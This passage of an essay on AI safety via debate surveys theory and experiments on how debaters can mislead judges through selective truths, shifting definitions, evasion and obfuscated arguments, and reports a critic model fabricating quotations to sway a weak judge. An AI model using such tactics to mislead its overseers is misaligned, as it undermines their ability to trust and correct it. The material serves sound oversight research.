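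Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play leads only to true answers. They prove that an N-round debate is truth-promoting whenever f depends on at most N features. Each debater has N turns, so either can reveal every relevant feature alone. The judge's belief then equals the true value whatever the other debater reveals, so any other answer would lose to the true one. By the same reasoning, a debater with every argument and unlimited time can force the verdict of the full graph.

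The guarantee can fail if f depends on even one more feature. With N + 1 relevant features, the error in the worst world can be 1, the maximum, and for some questions the average error is ½. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of problematic question.

**Unfair questions** need more evidence on one side than on the other. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all K of its bolts are sound, and they are. The honest debater has to reveal all K, while its opponent only has to avoid mentioning them. If the debate has K − 1 rounds, one bolt stays unrevealed. The judge's error then depends on its prior expectations. If it gave each bolt an even chance of being sound, it ends up assigning probability ½ to the bridge being safe. The maximum error of 1 occurs when the judge thought beforehand that a sound bolt was almost impossible, so that even seeing K − 1 sound bolts gives it no confidence in the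 last.

**Unstable questions** are ones whose answer can change with every new feature. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1, and the question is whether the number of 1s among K features is odd. If both values are equally likely, the judge's probability of "odd" stays at ½ until the last feature is revealed. Unless one debater can reveal all K, the best answer for both is ½, which is always off by ½ because the true answer is 0 or 1. If 1s are rare, the judge is confident that no more will turn up, so each new 1 switches the judge from one confident answer to the other.

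**Distracting questions** let a debater raise an alarm that takes time to answer. Suppose a bridge is safe, but a sensor shows a reading that nearly always means collapse. The sensor is faulty, which is just as rare. When the dishonest debater reveals the reading, the judge's belief that the bridge is safe drops to 0. The honest debater must use a turn to reveal the fault and restore that belief to its earlier value. A question can have many such alarms, and each may take several facts to answer, so the judge may run out of patience before the honest debater finishes. The honest debater knows the answer to each alarm and lacks only time. This differs from an obfuscated argument, whose flaw nobody can efficiently locate.

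The distracting reading is a misleading-but-true argument with a familiar structure. The reading attacks the claim that the bridge is safe, and the fault undercuts the reading. The model adds the assumption that each reply takes time, and alarms of this kind would do no harm if time were unlimited.

A debate can also get close to the truth before covering every feature, if most features matter little. In one variation, each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature, and changing feature i can change the answer by at most L/2ⁱ for some constant L. Kovařík and Carey prove that, under a slightly stronger version of this condition, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With L = 1, the bound is 1/8 after 9 rounds and 1/32 after 25. The condition might hold for a debate about the general size of a budget, but it does not hold for one about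 a proof with a single fatal gap.

### A judge who ignores selection

Kovařík and Carey also analyse questions on which each item is independent evidence for or against a claim. An item's weight is the natural logarithm of its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The weights of the revealed items add up to a total ℓ, and a judge who starts at even odds then assigns the claim a probability of 1/(1 + e^−ℓ).

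Suppose one item favours the claim with weight 2, and five oppose it with weight 1 each. The weights sum to 2 − 5 = −3, so the correct belief in the claim is 0.05. Each debater begins with its strongest item. After the first round, the debater supporting the claim has only irrelevant facts left to mention.

| Rounds | Weight for | Weight against | Total | Judge's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
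| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0.05 |

After one round, the judge thinks the claim is probably true, with probability 0.73. Nobody has lied, and the opponent has played as well as it could. In this model, debaters may give any probability as their answer, and the only optimal answer is the judge's final belief. In a one-round debate, both would therefore answer 0.73, and their agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

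Kovařík and Carey suggest that any debate is probably far from truth-promoting if its result depends heavily on who speaks last. This warning sign does not appear here, because the order of speaking makes no difference when items simply add up. Its absence does not mean that the debate has reached the truth.

The judge errs by updating as if the items had been drawn at random, when in fact each debater chose its best. A judge who allowed for this could do better even after one round. Suppose the judge knows that there are six relevant items and that both sides lead with their strongest. Then four items remain, each with a weight of at most 2 for the claim or 1 against it. The final total must lie between 1 − 4 = −3 and 1 + 8 = 9, which correspond to beliefs of 0.05 and more than 0.99, so the judge would know that the first round had not settled the question. Kovařík and Carey use the same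 kind of reasoning to bound the error and to decide when a debate can safely stop early.

This judge would learn more from the second round. The supporter of the claim started with a strong item but now offers an irrelevant one. It has evidently run out of supporting items, so the three remaining items must oppose the claim. Each has a weight of at most 1, so the correct belief is at least 0.05 but below 0.50. After two rounds, this judge would know that the claim was probably false, while a judge who ignores selection would stay at 0.50.

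### Judges who allow for selection

Debaters would change their behaviour if they knew the judge reasoned this way, so we need to analyse the judge and the debaters together. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts did this in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Their sceptical judge assumes that whatever a party leaves out is as bad for that party as possible.

Suppose a manufacturer has run ten trials and can prove the result of each, and the judge counts any missing trial as a failure. If all ten succeeded, the manufacturer will show all ten. If any failed, it gains nothing by hiding them, so the judge learns the truth in every case. In the six-item example, suppose a sceptical judge knows that no item weighs more than 1 against the claim. After hearing only the item in favour, this judge would assume that each of the other five weighs 1 against it, and would arrive at 0.05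 immediately.

This requires that the party can prove what it says and has the information the judge thinks it has. The judge has to know what the party wants and how many items of evidence there are. If the manufacturer ran only two trials and the judge thinks it ran ten, a sceptical judge will punish an honest report. The party must also have time to disclose everything, which a debate with a strict limit prevents. If each side may show only one item out of six, the judge cannot be sceptical of both sides, because scepticism towards the supporter implies that the four missing items oppose the claim, while scepticism towards the opponent implies that they favour it.

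Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition can replace scepticism. Suppose that whenever the judge is about to make a wrong decision, some party prefers the decision the judge would make with full information. That party then has reason to disclose the missing information, and the judge doesn't need to reason about anyone's motives. Like Kovařík and Carey's guarantee for N features, this result depends on the parties having the information and enough time to present it.

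When time is short, the judge can choose the rules instead. In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied a judge who announces in advance which combinations of arguments will win, and picks the rule that makes errors least likely in a debate of limited length. In their main example, each of five equally important facts supports one of the two sides, and the side with the majority is right. They found that under the best rules, the strength of a counterargument can depend on which argument it answers, even when the two facts are unrelated. Demanding a particular kind of reply tests whether a debater has many facts to choose from. The judge must know how likely each pattern of facts is, keep to the announced rule, and be sure that the debaters know the facts and cannot fake them.

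Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, show how powerful such rules can be. In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually coincided with higher or lower productivity. One economist can cite 32 historical cases and the other only 8, but the politician doesn't know which economist is which and has time to check only four cases from each. Both can supply four, so simply asking for examples doesn't reveal which economist has more cases.

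The politician could instead announce a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. The number of letters has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have some that qualify. Heckett and Conitzer turn this idea into two random rules:

- If neither economist knows which cases the other has, the politician ranks all possible sets of four cases for each side at random, and the higher-ranked set wins. One economist can form 35,960 sets and the other 70, so the wrong side has the top-ranked set with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%.
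- If the economists know each other's cases, the politician highlights about 0.45% of the sets at random. A highlighted set beats an ordinary one, and a published table of coin tosses decides between two highlighted ones. On average, the better-supported economist has about 162 highlighted sets from which to find a winning reply, and the other has 0.3. The politician picks the right side at least 99.99% of the time.

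These rules let the judge learn from arguments that nobody presents, because the examples a debater selects reveal something about how many it had to choose from. But the rules measure only how many true examples each side has. This works in the six-item example, where the opponent has five items and the supporter has one. If the supporter's item had a weight of 6, the total would be 1 and the belief 0.73, so the claim would probably be true. A rule based on counts would still favour the opponent. A debater could also split one observation into several to appear to have more examples.

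Finding the best rule is difficult in general. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether any rule always picks the right side is NP-complete, although a computer can quickly evaluate a given rule. The judge also needs a list of the possible situations and their probabilities. The politician's table would have about 65 million rows and as many columns, and the politician's question is much simpler than most that people would want AI debate to settle.

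### Do argument graphs belong in this theory?

Kovařík and Carey judged Dung's frameworks less relevant to their work for two reasons. Research on these frameworks focuses on non-monotonic reasoning, which they describe as reasoning where one can retract claims. It also takes the language of the debate and the structure of its arguments as given, whereas Kovařík and Carey wanted to study how arguments relate to a model of the world.

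The first objection is weak. As Caminada observed, deception by omission depends on defeasible inference, so a theory of misleading truths has to be non-monotonic. But a conclusion can change without anyone retracting a claim. In Governatori and colleagues' game, players add arguments to a common pool and never withdraw them, yet the verdict can change on every turn. Feature debate is non-monotonic in the same sense. As features are revealed, the judge expects the bridge to hold, then to collapse, then to hold again, although every revealed feature remains true.

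In the bridge example, the sensor's fault restores a position that an earlier argument had ruled out. A model that doesn't allow this leaves out much of the problem. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) use classical logic in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, so their model doesn't allow it. They adopt classical logic as a simplification and acknowledge that real arguments are often defeasible. The simplification suits their question, which is whether debaters who want the truth but dislike changing their minds will act in ways that keep the group from finding it.

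The second objection is stronger. Heckett and Conitzer similarly observe that argumentation theory takes as given which arguments defeat which. A Dung graph records that U attacks P but not why, and ASPIC+ derives the attack from rules that its user has to supply. Neither specifies how much an argument should change the judge's confidence. In the six-item example, the difference between 0.73 and 0.05 depends entirely on weights that a graph doesn't contain.

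However, feature debate makes its own assumption, which is that the judge knows the correct joint probability of all the features. Nobody knows this for an open question. Kovařík and Carey suggest replacing features with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how different facts affect one another's probabilities, but concede that such networks take a lot of computation and are hard to obtain. For debates with richer statements, they recommend tracking each debater's commitments with the dialogue rules of Henry Prakken, one of the developers of ASPIC+. These rules belong to formal argumentation, but not to Dung's version of it.

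Graphs can also show where adding up weights is a mistake. Suppose that, when a newspaper is reliable, it is four times as likely to forecast sun before a sunny weekend as before a wet one. The forecast's weight is ln 4, or about 1.4, and it raises the friend's belief in sun from 0.50 to 0.80. He then learns U, that this paper's forecasts are worthless. U is equally likely whether the weekend is sunny or wet, so its own weight is 0. A judge who treats the two items as independent would add 0 and stay at 0.80, although the correct belief is 0.50. In the graph, U is an undercutter, and the arrow from U to P shows that the forecast's weight depends on U.

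## Debate rules meant to expose misleading arguments

Unlike the perfectly calculating judges in these game-theoretic models, human judges need rules that make a misleading argument easier to see through. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI looked for such rules by running debates between people, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* (2020). One debater honestly defended the right answer to a tricky physics question, another defended a clearly worse answer, and a judge tried to tell which was which. One question was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

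At first, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, in messages of up to 350 characters. These debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The team then repeatedly ran debates, looked for tricks that beat the honest debater, and changed the rules to stop them. They ran these debates mostly among themselves and reported the tricks without win rates, so the trials show that such tricks can fool intelligent people but not how often.

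### How the dishonest debater won

The dishonest debaters' simplest trick was to evade questions. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. Judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had answered.

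Another trick dishonest debaters used was to control the framing by breaking the problem down in the wrong way, then making claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. Honest debaters who spent the debate attacking this case tended to do worse than those who presented their own.

To stop evasion, the team gave debates a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims and may object to each other's. The next round is about one disputed claim, and this continues until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to settle. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. This structure works well against a false claim, such as a wrong count of primes, but badly against the selective use of true ones. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), describe arguments in which each claim is correct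 but the overall implication is misleading. An honest debater must then choose one claim to dispute even though none of them is false.

The structure also let debaters shift definitions. In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the remaining ice, its displacement does increase, but the water does not spill over, because the air no longer takes up space below the waterline. If it means the ice and air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but displacement does not increase. The dishonest debater used the first meaning when the opponent disputed the increase, and the second when the opponent disputed the spill. Barnes and colleagues found that honest debaters could not reliably explain this to a judge within the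 250-character limit.

### The new rules and the two favourable trials

The proposed remedies would apply, for example, to the argument that a drug works because it succeeded in trials 1 and 2, when the opponent knows that it failed in the other eight.

Another rule lets debaters argue about the round itself. Each round includes an extra question about which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. The opponent accepts the two trial reports but disputes the answer to this question. The next round is about whether the reports support the conclusion, and the opponent can say that there were ten trials and eight failed. If the debater denies this, it makes a false statement that the trial records can refute. In ASPIC+ terms, the opponent could previously only undermine a premise, but can now also undercut the inference or rebut the conclusion.

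**Judging which answer is better.** Barnes and Christiano stopped asking judges whether claims were true and instead asked which answer was better, because truth can depend on interpretation, as with "The King of France is bald". The change also helps against omission. Suppose a debater asks the subquestion "How did the drug do in its trials?" and answers "It worked in trials 1 and 2". A judge who is asked whether this is true has to accept it, but one who is asked which answer is better can prefer the opponent's "It worked in two out of ten". However, debaters write their own subquestions. If the debater asks only whether the drug worked in trial 1, "yes" is the best possible answer, so the opponent still needs the question about the whole round.

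**Cross-examination.** Suppose the debater says "The drug worked in trials". This is true if it means some trials, but it supports the conclusion only if it means trials in general. Under this rule, the organisers save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot adapt its answer to the opponent's line of attack. The opponent asks whether "in trials" means most of the trials that took place:

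- If the copy says yes, the opponent disputes the claim, which is now false.
- If it says no, the opponent disputes the step from the claim to the conclusion.
- If it gives different answers when asked repeatedly, or avoids the question, the opponent quotes its replies to the judge.

The opponent can also ask how many trials there were. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends time on it only when someone quotes from it.

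To deal with framing, the team had both debaters present their cases at the same time, so the opponent can begin with all ten trials instead of having to start by attacking a case based on two.

All these rules depend on the opponent knowing about the missing trials. If it doesn't, it won't object, and under the 2020 rules its silence makes the misleading argument look stronger. The organisers told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest and that an unchallenged claim had no obvious good objections. Barnes and colleagues doubted that judges should interpret silence this way, because a debater's decision to object also depends on its chances of winning. For instance, a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that has more than a 10% chance of success.

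In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that researchers believe is larger and that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. But a person can't be copied halfway through a debate, so human debates need a substitute. One was to go back and replay the debate whenever a debater gave an answer the other had not expected, which required good faith from both. Another was to put the same question to a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Barnes and colleagues had not tested the teammate version when they described it, but they reported that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples.

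### When the opponent cannot find the flaw

The rules also failed to help an honest debater who knew that a conclusion was wrong but not why. On one physics question, Barnes was sure that, without friction, two pipes must squirt water equally far, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. Playing both sides, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

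Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They show how to use logic to construct a long argument with a single flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose statement F is false, and both debaters think statement A has a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest debater claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true, but neither debater knows which.

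The dishonest debater can then defend each claim in a similar way. To defend a claim X, it chooses another uncertain statement Y and asserts both "Y implies X" and "if Y implies X, then X". If X is true, both are true, and if X is false, exactly one is false. After ten stages of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, of which one is false. An opponent who chooses at random at every stage will reach the false claim in one debate out of 1,024.

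The judge cannot simply reject every long argument that someone says contains a mistake, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long honest argument. Checking a single step is unlikely to show whether an argument is sound, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct.

Selective truth differs from obfuscation because it involves no false step. The opponent in the drug example knows exactly what is missing and needs only a chance to say so. An opponent facing an obfuscated argument may have plenty of time and still not know what to say. Barnes could rebut the argument about the pipes with the one about perpetual motion, but she could not undermine or undercut it. The two problems overlap when an opponent is confident that the other side has chosen its evidence selectively but can't find what it left out. An opponent can claim that something is missing from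 an honest argument as easily as that there is a mistake somewhere in it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw if it had one. The argument must be either small or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are. Later protocols rely on robustness.

### Protocols for an uncertain opponent

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, present a protocol in which the opponent only has to express reasonable doubt. They first published it in 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem. The debate proceeds as follows:

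1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her answer into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how probable he thinks the subclaims are.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice receives a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate. In later rounds, she gains if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they are inconsistent in the opposite direction. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

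Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can reject the conclusion without finding the flaw by saying that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one is false. Alice can only guess which subclaim to pick, and will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's probability is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten subclaims again in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01, so obfuscation helps her very little.

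Because Bob can slightly doubt everything, Alice cannot use some correct arguments. To succeed, she needs a ρ-stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes with probability at most ρε if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. "Stability" has a different meaning for incomplete frameworks.

For example, suppose the conclusion is that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 studies support the drug, one error is enough and ρ is 50. A conclusion that requires all 99 studies to be right has a ρ of 99.

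Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on Alice's payoff. If she is honest, has a stable breakdown and can answer all its subclaims, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, where d is the depth of the recursion. If she gives the right answer on only a fraction c of questions, some Bob can limit her average payoff to c/ρᵈ⁺¹ plus a small error, even if her arguments are unstable. Training should therefore reward her for being right. Bob may need somewhat more computing power than Alice, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so the method is practical only if Alice breaks each claim into only a few parts.

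*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) simplifies the procedure. Alice again lists subclaims, but now says which are true. Bob either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in her answers, in which case she loses immediately, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. He calculates the odds of picking each subclaim from how much the conclusion depends on it. In the 99-study example, he randomly picks one of the 66 studies that Alice says support the drug. If her conclusion is false, she is wrong about at least 17 of them, so he has a better than one in four chance of picking a wrong answer, even without knowing which answers are wrong.

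| | Prover-estimator debate | October 2026 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next subclaim? | Alice | Bob, at random |
| Does Bob estimate probabilities for the subclaims? | Yes | No |
| Does Bob's best strategy depend on Alice's? | Yes | No |
| When does the guarantee against false answers hold? | On average over many questions | On every question |

In the October protocol, a single debate of depth d catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1/64, and repeating the debate 191 times raises the chance of catching the false answer at least once above 95%. Checking every claim would mean examining 99³, or about 970,000. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only question the human judge and uses no information about how the judge reaches answers.

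Both protocols reject some correct arguments, such as a long mathematical proof in which an error in any step would invalidate the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for less exact subclaims.

### The assumption that rules out omission

The argument from two favourable trials would pass the checks in the October protocol. Suppose Alice's subclaims are that trial 1 succeeded and that trial 2 succeeded, and the debate uses the rule that a drug works if most of the listed trials succeeded. An error in either subclaim would remove the majority, so ρ is only 2, which makes the argument more stable than the one from 66 studies out of 99. Whichever trial Bob picks, the judge will find that it succeeded, and the protocol doesn't let Bob point out that eight trials are missing.

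This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes a suitable rule for combining subclaims. Let L(x) be the correct answer to question x, and let M be the rule that turns answers z₁, …, z_q to subquestions y₁, …, y_q into an answer to x. The rule may accept a list of subquestions only if

M(x, y, z) = L(x) whenever zᵢ = L(yᵢ) for every i.

Correct answers to the listed subquestions must always produce the correct answer to the original question. In the drug example they don't, because both trials succeeded but the drug does not work. So a valid rule would have had to reject Alice's list before the debate began. The proofs for prover-estimator debate also assume that correct answers to the subclaims determine the correct answer to the claim above them.

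This assumption excludes misleading omissions from the start. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also requires that people can easily verify that the rule has this property, and it allows the rule to reject correct lists that are hard to verify. When a public register contains every trial, the rule can require Alice to include them all. For an open question, nobody has a register of relevant considerations, and a rule cautious enough to be valid might have to reject almost every argument.

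Another option is to make completeness a subclaim. Alice would then have to claim falsely that there were no other trials, and Bob could catch her. The conclusion now requires all three subclaims, so ρ rises from 2 to 3 and Bob picks the false one with probability 1/3. Adding such a requirement always raises ρ by exactly one, so it does little harm to a robust argument. But the debate would then be about whether any other trials exist, and the judge would need some way to check. Without a register, confirming that "nothing relevant is missing" is as hard as ruling out the catch-all objection that "there is some unknown reason to distrust this".

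The 2020 rules let an opponent point out a missing fact by arguing about the whole round, but they cannot deal with obfuscation. The newer protocols deal with obfuscation for stable arguments but assume that nothing important is missing. A designer could try to combine the two approaches by letting Bob dispute Alice's list, but the existing proofs do not cover that move. Even a correct verdict does not determine what else the judge comes to believe. Holland and colleagues show that, by choosing among acceptable statements, a debater can convey information about something the judge was not asked to decide.

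### Debate as a game on an argument graph

Objections and replies, as in the debate over whether to holiday in Alaska or Bali, correspond more closely to an argument graph. Suppose Alice states an argument, Bob attacks it, Alice attacks Bob's argument, and they continue in turn until one of them has no reply and loses. On a finite graph without cycles, Alice has a winning strategy exactly when her opening argument is in the grounded extension.

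The reasoning starts with the arguments that nothing attacks. Alice wins immediately with any of these, and all of them are in the grounded extension. With any other argument, she wins if she can answer each possible attack with an argument that itself wins. Her possible answers lie further back along the chains of attacks, so we can assume we have already shown that the winning ones are those in the grounded extension. Alice's argument then wins exactly when the grounded extension defends it, which is also the condition for belonging to the grounded extension.

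The forecast graph has a cycle, because P (the paper predicts sun) and T (the television predicts rain) attack each other. The correspondence still holds if an endless exchange counts as a loss for Alice. If she opens with T, Bob replies with P, and she answers with U (the paper is unreliable) and wins because he has no reply. If she opens with P, Bob replies with U and wins. Without U, the players would repeat P and T forever, so Alice could not win with either, just as the grounded extension would contain neither.

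Two strong players who know the full graph therefore reach its grounded verdict, although the judge sees only one path through it.

Demski (2020), in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, defends debate with a similar idea. He defines a "defeater" as an explanation of what is wrong with a proposal, and assumes that every bad argument has one, including every bad defeater. In his example, one AI system advises someone to spend $100 on a kitten. Another objects that the person might have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, which restores its original advice. After each turn, the judge evaluates the new argument as if nobody will defeat it. A player gains one point for apparently defeating the previous argument and loses two if the other player apparently defeats that player's argument.

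In graph terms, this judge always evaluates the disclosed graph and relies on the players to correct the result. In a finite graph without cycles, Demski's assumption holds automatically, because every argument outside the grounded extension has an attacker inside it. It is unclear whether a human judge will recognise the right attacks. If a dishonest player can always find a reply that sounds convincing, the judge will keep changing sides and whoever speaks last will win.

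Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued in the discussion of the essay that honesty wins if the convincing dishonest replies run out before the debate ends, but is only one of several equilibria if they never run out. Demski conceded that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring system to an ordinary zero-sum one. Shah also showed how to write a series of defeaters as a tree of subquestions, starting with "What is the best defeater to A?" The judge has to take the answer on trust, because seeing one defeater does not rule out a better one. The tree therefore also depends on the assumption that nothing important is missing.

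Some researchers propose debate for questions of interpretation, such as whether a model is scheming or behaving as it thinks researchers expect. Because these questions have no known answers to check against, they would treat a claim as justified when it has survived organised attempts to defeat it. This resembles grounded acceptance, except that investigators are still building the argument graph, so a wrong claim may survive because nobody has looked hard enough for an objection. With enough computing power, someone could also find evidence for almost any interpretation. The proposed safeguards are to approach the disagreement in several independent ways and to track how support for each side changes as both receive more computing power. These would make it harder to win with selected evidence, but they would not show when the search for objections was complete.

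Argument graphs are less closely related to the protocols with the strongest guarantees. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that prover-estimator debate does not have the argument and counterargument of the 2018 game. Its subclaims support a conclusion, and Bob, the estimator, expresses doubt by assigning probabilities, so he has no equivalent of an undercutter.

### Rules still waiting for human tests

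In its August 2025 research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK government's AI Security Institute called for experiments to replicate the benefit of cross-examination with people. It noted that more recent human debates had not used the rule. It also said that nobody had tested prover-estimator debate empirically and that it knew of no work on how small changes to the inputs affect such protocols when people take part.

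The later theoretical papers do not fill these gaps. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still described using their ideas in practical training experiments as the central empirical question, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* contains proofs but no experiments. The OpenAI team tried two of these rules in human debates, arguing about the round and judging which answer is better, but did not report judges' accuracy with and without them.

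Cross-examination should now be easier to test, because researchers can save an exact copy of an AI debater and have people act only as judges. To test whether it exposes omissions, they would also need to vary what the opponent knows. They could use an opponent that knows about the eight failed trials to see whether the rule helps it convince the judge, and one that doesn't to see whether questioning can bring the failures to light.

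## Experiments with human and model judges

Some experiments come close to testing omission, because they let debaters use only real passages from a text that the judge cannot read in full. Under this rule, a debater that defends a wrong answer has to mislead through its choice of passages. The 2018 game with pixels worked on the same principle, but these experiments use language, and most have human judges.

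### Quoting from a hidden text

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, built a very simple version of debate. The multiple-choice questions came from reading exams for Chinese students of English, whose teachers had written plausible wrong options. For each option, a software agent picked the one sentence in the passage that it predicted was most likely to make a question-answering model choose that option. The agents could only quote the passage, so they could not make up false statements. People then answered the question after seeing only the sentence that one agent had picked.

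The table gives results for 100 questions with four options each.

| What readers saw | Chose the agent's option when it was right | Chose the agent's option when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Sentence picked by the best agent | 74.6% | 31.1% |
| Sentence picked by a person | 75.1% | 30.4% |

Reading one genuine sentence from the passage roughly doubled the chance that a reader would choose a particular wrong answer, though right answers were still much easier to support. The agent chose sentences about as well as people did, and it had no opponent in this test. When readers saw evidence for every answer, they could answer accurately from about a fifth of the passage.

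*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added arguments to the quotations. Fourteen freelance writers read passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, using up to 500 characters and one to three excerpts. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question, too little time to read the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw the excerpts and the arguments. Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the excerpts but no arguments.

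One question asks what showed the humility of Si, a space pilot. The right answer is that he did not realise that people in a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that it was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch, and quoted the line in the story about how he would have preferred a more tangible reward. The quotation is genuine, but wanting a better reward is weak evidence of humility. An opponent would have to challenge the inference from the quotation to humility, and could not do so here because the two writers worked independently.

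Parrish and her co-authors suspected that this was why the arguments had not helped, so they added a round of counter-arguments. But people again did about equally well with and without arguments (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*).

Longer debates gave better results. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used stories of the same kind but did not let the judge read them. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between skilled human debaters. They were right 74% of the time after consultancy, in which one adviser talks to the judge unopposed and argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Debate was not effective with GPT-4 as the debater, according to the summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

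*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports stronger results with language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they answered without the story or any debate. These gains look much larger than the ten points in the 2023 experiment, but they are measured against judges who had to guess. The 2023 baseline was consultancy, in which judges hear at least some quotations.

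Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar effect from training debaters against copies of themselves. This may be because a better debater is more likely to find the passage its opponent left out. But a better debater also explains its evidence more clearly, and judges' accuracy alone doesn't show which of these matters more.

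### What a checked quotation guarantees

In both the 2023 and 2024 experiments, software let the judge distinguish genuine quotations from invented ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper from August 2026, shows why this helps. In it, one model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to critique the solutions, while a weaker model judged. In one version, the researchers weakened the judge further by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed, even though it had access to the solution.

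A quotation check prevents debaters from inventing quotations, but it confirms only that the words appear in the text. The judge still can't see the next page, where the narrator may turn out to have been lying, and the check doesn't establish that a remark about a gold watch is evidence of humility. In ASPIC+ terms, the check makes the quotation an axiom, which can't be attacked, but the inference drawn from it can still be undercut. An opponent who knows about the next page can quote it, and the same check will confirm that quotation too.

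Omissions are easier to expose in these experiments because both debaters have the complete text and the judge can trust any passage that either one quotes. In graph terms, both debaters know the full graph and can prove its premises, though they may not have room to disclose all of it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, observe that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. They take this as a sign that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from checking reasoning better. This makes the results less impressive for anyone who hopes that debate will help judges with difficult reasoning, but it is encouraging for the problem of omission, where the opponent needs to retrieve the evidence that the other side left out.

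### Rhetoric in debates about detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) restricted debaters to the facts of a story and varied how they argued. The experiment used four short detective stories with known solutions. In one, a high-school quarterback called Eddie disappears because his mother, afraid that football will injure him, has locked him in a room at home. One debater accuses the mother, and the other accuses Eddie. The wrong suspect in each story was the innocent character readers most often thought guilty.

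Both debaters were language models with access to the whole story, and the judge had not read it. Each debate had six turns:

1. Each side described the case, using preselected facts that favoured it but making no accusation.
2. Each side accused its suspect and explained the evidence.
3. Each side rebutted the other, without introducing new evidence.

The experimenters then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgement:

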